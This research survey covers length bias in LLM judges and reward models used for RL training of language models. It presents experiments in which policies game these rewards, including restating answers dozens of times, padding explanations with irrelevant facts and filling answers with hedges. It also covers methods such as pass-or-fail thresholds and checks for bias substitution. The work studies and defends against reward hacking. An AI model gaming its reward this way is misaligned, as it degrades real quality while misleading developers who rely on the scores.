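Some length bias remains after debiasing because the raw score fell more steeply with length among correct solutions (from 0.92 to 0.61) than among incorrect ones (from 0.37 to 0.17). Both need the same offset, because during training no one has checked which solutions are correct. The average offset is therefore too small for correct solutions and too large for incorrect ones.

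### Four strengths of correction

Li and colleagues then trained four policies directly on the critic's score, each with a different amount of correction. One run used no correction. Two used the offsets up to 2,828 and 3,558 tokens respectively and kept the offset constant for longer solutions. The last used the whole curve, refitted on solutions that finished within the limit.

Each run's debiasing strength is how much the offset varied among eight solutions to the same problem, as a percentage of the average score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. A strength of 56% means that the offset varied by 56% of that gap, not that the correction removed 56% of the bias.

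The accuracy figures come from AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition. Each policy attempted every problem eight times per evaluation. The starting policy solved 21.2%. Accuracy under ordinary PPO training with checked answers peaked at 25.0% and ended at 21.7%.

| Debiasing strength | Training steps | Change in length | Cut off at the limit by the end | Peak AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
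| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 5% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 23% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 26% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 97% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy wrote shorter solutions, which the critic's bias favored. With the full curve as the correction, it wrote longer ones until almost all of them reached the length limit. Both policies ended less accurate than they began.

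At 56%, the correction had become a source of reward. It subtracted offsets ranging from +0.108 for the shortest solutions to −0.129 for the longest, so the longest gained 0.237 points relative to the shortest, almost as much as the average gap of 0.256 between correct and incorrect solutions. This bonus was meant to cancel the critic's penalty on long solutions in the calibration sample, so a policy that learns to write long solutions the critic penalizes less can keep part of the bonus.

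The change in output length closely follows the debiasing strength, but there is only one run per setting, and the runs stopped at different steps. The 16% run looks like the best compromise because its output length hardly changed. Its final accuracy was also within a point of the starting policy's, but the run was much shorter than the two with stronger debiasing. The sweep also doesn't show which output length is best, because changing the debiasing strength altered length and accuracy together.

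The peak of 29.2% was the highest AIME 2026 accuracy in the study, but it was partly luck, since it is the best of many noisy evaluations. Adjusting for picking the maximum lowers it to 25.7%. That is still above the 21.4% to 22.7% of the pass-or-fail runs described below, so the critic's exact scores may have helped the policy for a while. A version that compared solutions within groups, as GRPO does, peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%.

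### Restated answers as a warning sign

To find out what filled the longer solutions, Li and colleagues inspected 256 training solutions at each of several points in the 56% run.

| Measure | Step 1 | Step 110 (near the peak) | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a solution states its answer | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Answers in a final-answer box | 1.6 | 1.8 | 34.9 |
| Solutions that never end their reasoning | 25% | 36% | 91% |
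| Text repeated word for word | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Accuracy on training problems | 43.0% | 52.7% | 49.6% |

The policy had learned to repeat its answer many times. Restating an answer makes a solution longer but no more correct, so the behavior looks much more like exploitation than careful reasoning. The wording varied enough that a check for verbatim repetition would have missed it.

Two other common checks would not have revealed it either. The randomness of the policy's word choices hardly changed, and the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the share of solutions that were correct. Accuracy on the training problems was still above its starting level at step 250. The fall in AIME accuracy would have shown a developer that the policy had got worse, but not why.

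Across the inspected points, held-out accuracy correlated at −0.87 with the number of restatements and only −0.51 with length. Restatements had more than doubled by the time accuracy peaked, so a developer might use them to decide when to stop training. In the 16% run, where accuracy fell much less, restatements rose only from 1.9 to 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest building a stopping rule on this measure but did not test one. They found the pattern in a run that had already failed, and a policy trained on a different score might pad its answers in another way.

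A second experiment with an exact measure of quality suggests that it will. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts about the request had determined the decision. One flawed reward checked whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three mattered. The flawed reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Counting the cited facts exposed the padding, but a length check would have missed it because the explanations' word counts stayed unremarkable.

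### Turning the score into pass or fail

Li and colleagues' main method keeps the length correction but gives a solution a reward of 1 if its corrected score is above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. They chose this threshold so that the share of calibration solutions scoring above it equalled the share that were correct. On that sample, the reward agreed with the answer checker 93.4% of the time.

Suppose a policy can raise a solution's corrected score from 0.70 to 0.85 by restating the answer. If the score is the reward, the policy gains 0.15. Under the pass-or-fail rule, both versions pass and earn 1, so restating the answer adds no reward. The incentive to add text remains near the threshold, where a small change in length can turn a fail into a pass.

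In three runs without any checked answers, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value over at least 310 steps. The offsets in these runs had a strength of 91%, well above the 56% that led to runaway length when the score itself was the reward. The threshold is therefore probably the main reason length stayed stable, although no run used exactly these offsets without the threshold.

A threshold alone was not enough. When solutions passed on a raw score above 0.6, with no length correction, they became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points, probably because shorter solutions passed more easily.

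After 300 steps, one of the three corrected runs averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for training on checked answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so a policy that learned nothing would have come close too. Over their last ten evaluations, the three runs averaged 22.1% on AIME, compared with 22.5% for training on checked answers. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, they averaged 72.3%, slightly below the starting policy's 73.6% and further below the 74.7% for training on checked answers.

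Some evidence suggests that the policies did learn. The estimated chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 32.1% to 37.2%, compared with 34.4% for training on checked answers. The results are stronger evidence that pass-or-fail scoring avoids the collapse seen in the sweep than that it can replace checked answers.

The reward also became less accurate as the policy changed. At the start, the share of solutions that passed was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. True accuracy on the training problems had risen only from about 52% to between 53% and 54%, so most of the increase in reward did not come from more correct solutions.

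The critic still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about as well as before, which suggests that the fixed threshold had become too lenient. Refitting the threshold during training might help, but Li and colleagues did not try this. When they used the answer checker for a random half of the solutions, the gap ended at 1.3 points.

### Pass-or-fail rewards in other studies

Limiting how much a policy can gain from a flawed score has worked elsewhere. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models with a reward for each step of a mathematical solution. The models learned to add pointless steps, eventually writing steps of a single word or an emoji. Capping the reward for each step at zero stopped extra steps from raising the total, and training became stable.

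Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used several reward levels instead of two. Their method groups answers whose rewards are too close to distinguish reliably and gives each group one reward, so small differences in style no longer affect the reward. They tested it on a reward model they had trained to reward hedging words such as "possibly" as well as correct answers. The policy filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate when trained on the original rewards, but it hedged less and stayed accurate when trained on the grouped ones. Clipping extreme rewards worked when hedging determined 10% of the training preferences but failed badly at 20%.

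With four existing reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made none clearly worse. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers warn that coarser rewards may slow learning.

The test an answer must pass matters as much as the number of levels. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave an answer a reward of 1 only if a model found nothing in it that contradicted web documents. This lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the policy's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.9%. Rewarding the percentage of supported claims lowered the share of false claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but the LC win rate fell to 42.2%.

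Converting that percentage into pass or fail at 50% did not solve the problem, because the reward still depended on style. When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy exploited the stricter test too, by writing very short, uninformative answers, which contain few claims to contradict. A length correction estimated on ordinary answers might not have accounted for such answers.

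Pass-or-fail rewards also discard differences in quality. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects in images and found that a pass-or-fail reward treated all boxes good enough to pass the same. Models trained on that reward did worse on stricter tests than a model trained on the full score. This matters little in mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong, but an essay that passes may still have plenty of room to improve.

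A policy can't learn from a reward that every answer earns. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a reward based only on whether the explanation named the right decision gave no training signal in 137 of 150 steps, because every answer in each group received the same reward.

### Applying the method to other scores

Li and colleagues tested one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and ran each strength in the sweep only once. The three main pass-or-fail runs were repeats under the same conditions. Larger models may find other ways to exploit the score, or may need less correction.

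The offsets also need adjusting when conditions change. For a run with a 4,096-token limit, the researchers refitted them on new solutions, but the critic still favoured shorter solutions over longer ones with the same outcome. The researchers had to multiply the offsets by 1.7 to remove this preference. That run then trained without trouble, even though about half of its solutions never finished.

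The main obstacle to using the method with LLM judges is that it needs known outcomes. Li and colleagues could estimate the bias within correct and incorrect solutions because a program had checked all 512 of them. For an email or a medical explanation, someone would first have to sort a sample of answers by quality without being influenced by their length. If those ratings favoured long answers, part of the bias would count as quality, and the offsets would leave it in the reward.

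## How to tell a removed bias from a relocated one

When no program can verify the answers, developers usually test a correction on answers collected in advance, checking whether the corrected score agrees better with human choices or depends less on answer length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot show that the correction will work once a policy is optimized against the score.

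### Five outcomes

A developer can test a correction by training two policies from the same starting policy, one on the original score and one on the corrected score. The developer then compares their answers on true quality and on unwanted features that the correction did not target. If the correction targets length, those features might include confidence and flattery.

| Outcome | True quality | Other unwanted features |
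|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

These categories describe what changed without identifying the cause. The heaviest length penalty in the GRPO experiment therefore counts as bias substitution even if the extra confidence did no harm.

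A change in either direction counts as a side effect, so a length correction that raised quality and reduced flattery would be labeled a success with side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy optimized to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or flattery became both more verbose and more flattering. Removing the reward for verbosity might therefore reduce flattery too. Readers should check which way each feature moved as well as the label.

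Under the definitions, a feature is unwanted if it carries no information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known. Few real features meet this condition exactly. Length, for instance, often carries some information about quality. A policy that shifts towards a partly informative feature therefore does not count as bias substitution, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their categories miss some cases for this reason.

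The definitions also compare only averages. A policy that hedges less on hard questions and more on easy ones could keep the same average confidence while becoming less trustworthy.

Measured changes are almost never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a change within the margin of error as no change. The risk of a false alarm then grows with the number of features. With ten independent features and a 95% interval for each, at least one will appear to change by chance about 40% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to miss a real substitution.

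### A worked example

A simplified version of their proof describes each answer by its length, confidence and quality, measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The correction deletes length from the score:

original score = length + confidence + quality

corrected score = confidence + quality

Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty of 4 times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by e^(score/4), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores 4 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7.

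When the features follow a normal distribution, each feature in the score raises its own average after training by 1/4 and changes every other feature's average by the correlation between the two, divided by 4.

Suppose that in the starting policy's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because long answers hedge more, and +0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The averages after training are then:

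| Feature | Original score | Corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (1 − 0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.200 | (−0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = −0.050 | −0.250 |
| Confidence | (1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.125 | 1 / 4 = 0.250 | +0.125 |
| Quality | (1 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.325 | 1 / 4 = 0.250 | −0.075 |

The reward for length favoured hedged answers, which kept confidence down, and it also favoured better answers. Removing that reward is bias substitution, because it makes answers more confident and lowers their quality.

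If the correlation between length and quality is −0.3 instead, the original score gives an average quality of only (1 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.175. The corrected score still gives 0.250, so quality rises by 0.075. Confidence rises by 0.125 as before, and the same correction is now a success with side effects. Other correlations in the starting policy produce the remaining outcomes:

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
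|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.075 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.125 | +0.075 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | 0 | Bias substitution |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.125 | −0.075 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.075 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Suppose the developer tests the correction on a fixed set of answers from other models, in which the three features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correction lowers the correlation between score and length from 0.58 to zero. It also raises the share of random pairs in which the better answer scores higher, from about 70% to 75%. The developer gets the same results in all six rows of the table, because the test set does not depend on the starting policy.

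A smaller penalty for leaving the starting policy would make every change larger without altering any outcome. In the first case, a penalty of 2 would raise confidence by 0.25 and lower quality by 0.15.

### What the theorems establish

The first theorem shows that, for any fixed penalty, there are four starting policies for which the same correction leads to four different outcomes: success, success with side effects, bias substitution and overcorrection. The test set, the score, the true quality of each answer and the list of unwanted features are the same in all four cases, so no statistic computed from the test set alone, such as accuracy, a correlation or a regression coefficient, can distinguish them. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer, and however large or varied the fixed test set is.

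A simple linear example is enough for the proof, because one set of counterexamples rules out a guarantee. Fixed test sets can still be useful, though. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on preference data with different amounts of error and used other reward models in place of true quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policies under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy was a useful guide on average, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

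Fluri and colleagues (2025) had already proved that a reward model with a small average error on its training data can still lead to a poor policy. The newer theorem applies this idea to corrections and to every possible statistic from the test set.

The proof applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If the starting policy wrote them and the developer knows the penalty, the developer can estimate what training would produce by weighting each answer by e^(score/penalty). Doing this with both the original and corrected scores gives the change in each feature without any training. In the worked example, such a test set would show whether the correlation between length and quality was +0.3 or −0.3.

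This estimate becomes unreliable when training produces answers that the starting policy rarely writes. For example, the mathematics policy that learned to restate its answer probably did so rarely in its early solutions, which would leave few cases to reweight.

The theorem doesn't cover length-controlled (LC) win rates and Arena ratings because they evaluate answers written by the finished policy. They estimate the change in true quality but don't measure changes in other features, so they cannot distinguish a clean success from one with side effects, or bias substitution from overcorrection. If the judge or the voters favor a feature that increased, the quality estimate will also be too high.

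The theorem matters less to someone who only wants to compare finished models, because no policy will change in response to the score. They still need to know whether the correction is fair to those models, but they can learn much of this from existing answers.

According to the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome using data from both optimized policies, the true quality of the policies' answers, and a list of the unwanted features. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these quantities. The theorem also covers policies trained with DPO. It is useful for specifying what to measure, but it doesn't make true quality any easier to measure.

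### Checks on existing answers

A benchmark builder can begin with checks that require no training. For a regression or stratified correction, the first is to publish, for each model, the share of prompts on which its answer is within 25% of the baseline's length. A high share means that the equal-length comparison is based on actual verdicts. The share does not show why longer answers win, so the correction may still remove credit for useful detail. For a fixed penalty, the builder should instead test the slope on models that were not used to estimate it.

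Controlled edits can show whether the judge rewards the feature itself. The builder should pad some answers and remove substance from others, then compute the corrected score for each version. A good correction removes the gain from padding without hiding the loss of substance. The builder should also check the edits, because even light revisions can change much of the wording. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, GPT-4 Turbo minimally revised another model's answers to improve them. On average, only 43% of the distinct tokens across an original and its revision appeared in both, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer from scratch.

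Edits test only the changes someone thought to make. They can show that a judge no longer rewards padding, but not what a policy will do instead.

Anyone who plans to optimize the score should next sample several answers per prompt from the starting policy and compute the correlation between score and length within each prompt. The best-of-N retest showed that a correlation across all prompts is not enough.

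A near-zero correlation between score and length within a prompt does not prove that the judge is fair, because the longer answers may be better. Where someone has checked the answers, comparing only those with the same outcome can help separate bias from merit. The correlation also does not measure bias toward confident or flattering answers.

The result can depend on which answers the analyst used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed score that falls with length among very short answers and rises with length among longer ones. They fit a linear correction to each of two test sets that differ only in average length, and keep the starting policy the same. With answers of average length, the estimated length coefficient is 1.0. The correction subtracts this length effect, and quality falls by 0.10 after optimization.

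When answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated coefficient is −1.4, so the correction adds a reward for length and strengthens the score's existing preference for it. Quality then rises by 0.14, but only because longer answers happen to be better under this starting policy. Fitting the correction on two collections of answers, such as one judged by people and one judged by a model, would give some warning of this.

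### Checks on optimized policies

The next step is to optimize against the original and corrected scores separately. Best-of-N takes less compute than training and lets the developer compare the answers each score selects. But it only chooses among answers the starting policy already writes, so it may miss behaviour that develops over hundreds of training steps. A short training run can reveal some of that behaviour, although harm may still appear later.

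Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families, because in their theorem the starting policy alone determines the outcome. Repeated runs also matter because accuracy varied widely between runs in the GRPO experiment.

If quality falls, the developer should repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. If removing half of the estimated length effect gives better answers than removing none of it, the full correction was too strong and the developer can reduce it. If every strength lowers quality, the correction is probably removing something useful, and the developer needs a different one. In the worked example with a correlation of +0.3, removing half of the length term lowers quality by half as much as removing all of it, so no partial correction is better than leaving the score alone.

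The spread of the scores also needs checking. Deleting length in the worked example reduces the standard deviation of the score on the test set from 1.73 to 1.41. If the penalty for leaving the starting policy is fixed, smaller differences in score weaken optimization, which can change the policy by itself. Multiplying the corrected score by 1.22 restores the original spread. Quality then falls by 0.019 instead of 0.075, and confidence rises by 0.181 instead of 0.125.

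A change in scale does not affect accuracy on a test set, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves the rankings. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction is an easy way to show the change. Scale does not affect best-of-N, which only picks the highest-scoring answer, and GRPO largely cancels it by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

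Before looking at the results, the developer should write down which other features to measure in the optimized policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and also mention formatting and hedging. Refusals are also worth measuring, since they are often short. The list shows readers what the developer looked for, and prevents the developer from choosing only features whose results look good. These measurements can show that a listed feature changed, but not whether that change affected quality.

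Finally, the developer should compare both policies on tasks with known answers, or have people rate their outputs. This is the most direct check on quality, but a test may miss the ability that was lost, as MMLU did in the GRPO experiment. Tests with known answers also leave out much of what makes an email or an explanation useful.

Human ratings can fill part of that gap if the analyst looks beyond overall agreement. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated ratings of 120 short requests written by learners of English to show why. In the simulation, three LLM judges, each using four prompt versions, and three human raters scored every request from 0 to 5. Kishore built a preference for length into the LLM scores but not the human ones.

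The judges did very well on the usual checks. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed closely, and the combined LLM score had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score and almost the same mean. Kishore found the bias only by subtracting the human score from the LLM score and regressing the difference on length. For each additional standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, the LLM score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score. The shared bias also made the judges look more reliable, because they all gave higher scores to the same long answers.

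This regression is easy to add to any benchmark that already has human ratings. A benchmark builder can also run it on the corrected score to see whether the difference still rises with length or now falls. It measures only how much more the judge favours length than people do, so it cannot detect a preference that both share. Replacing length with confidence or formatting would test for other biases.

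### Features missing from the list

The main objection to this approach is that no list of features is complete, so a policy can always exploit something that nobody measured. Newly discovered biases support this objection. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can favour the writing styles of particular models and respond to the order of answers, in addition to better-known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

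An automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, found stranger examples. It rewrote answers without changing their length and tested how Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from the GRPO experiment, scored them. Of 17 candidate features, 10 received higher scores from the reward model but lower scores from a strong LLM judge. They included a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to list. The search did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit these features.

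Bias substitution has a precedent in image recognition. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which suppressing one known shortcut made image classifiers rely more on another that the correction had not covered.

One response is to correct for many features at once. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for biases that are more varied and complex than a linear link with length. A broader correction leaves a policy fewer features to exploit, but the theorem still applies if the developer tests the correction only on fixed answers. In their survey, Lamparth and colleagues include this method among those whose effect on the resulting policy's quality remains unclear, because the published experiments did not isolate that effect.

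A developer can detect harm even with an incomplete list. In the GRPO experiment, TriviaQA accuracy would have revealed the loss even if nobody had measured confidence. The list helps explain a loss and can reveal side effects when quality rises. A loss is harder to detect when neither the list nor the quality tests cover it, for example if a policy gives less useful advice but developers test it only on trivia.

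Reading the answers can reduce this risk. People or a language model can compare answers from the two policies without knowing which is which and describe any differences. The developer can then measure those differences on new prompts. Li and colleagues found the repeated answers by inspecting training solutions, after the usual statistics had missed them. Automated searches can also suggest features, but the developer still has to measure them in the optimized policy's answers.

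Even thorough checks support only a limited claim, which Lamparth and colleagues phrase as "no substitution within the measured panel." They expect developers to correct learned rewards repeatedly, so a bias that one round of checks misses may become the target of the next correction.
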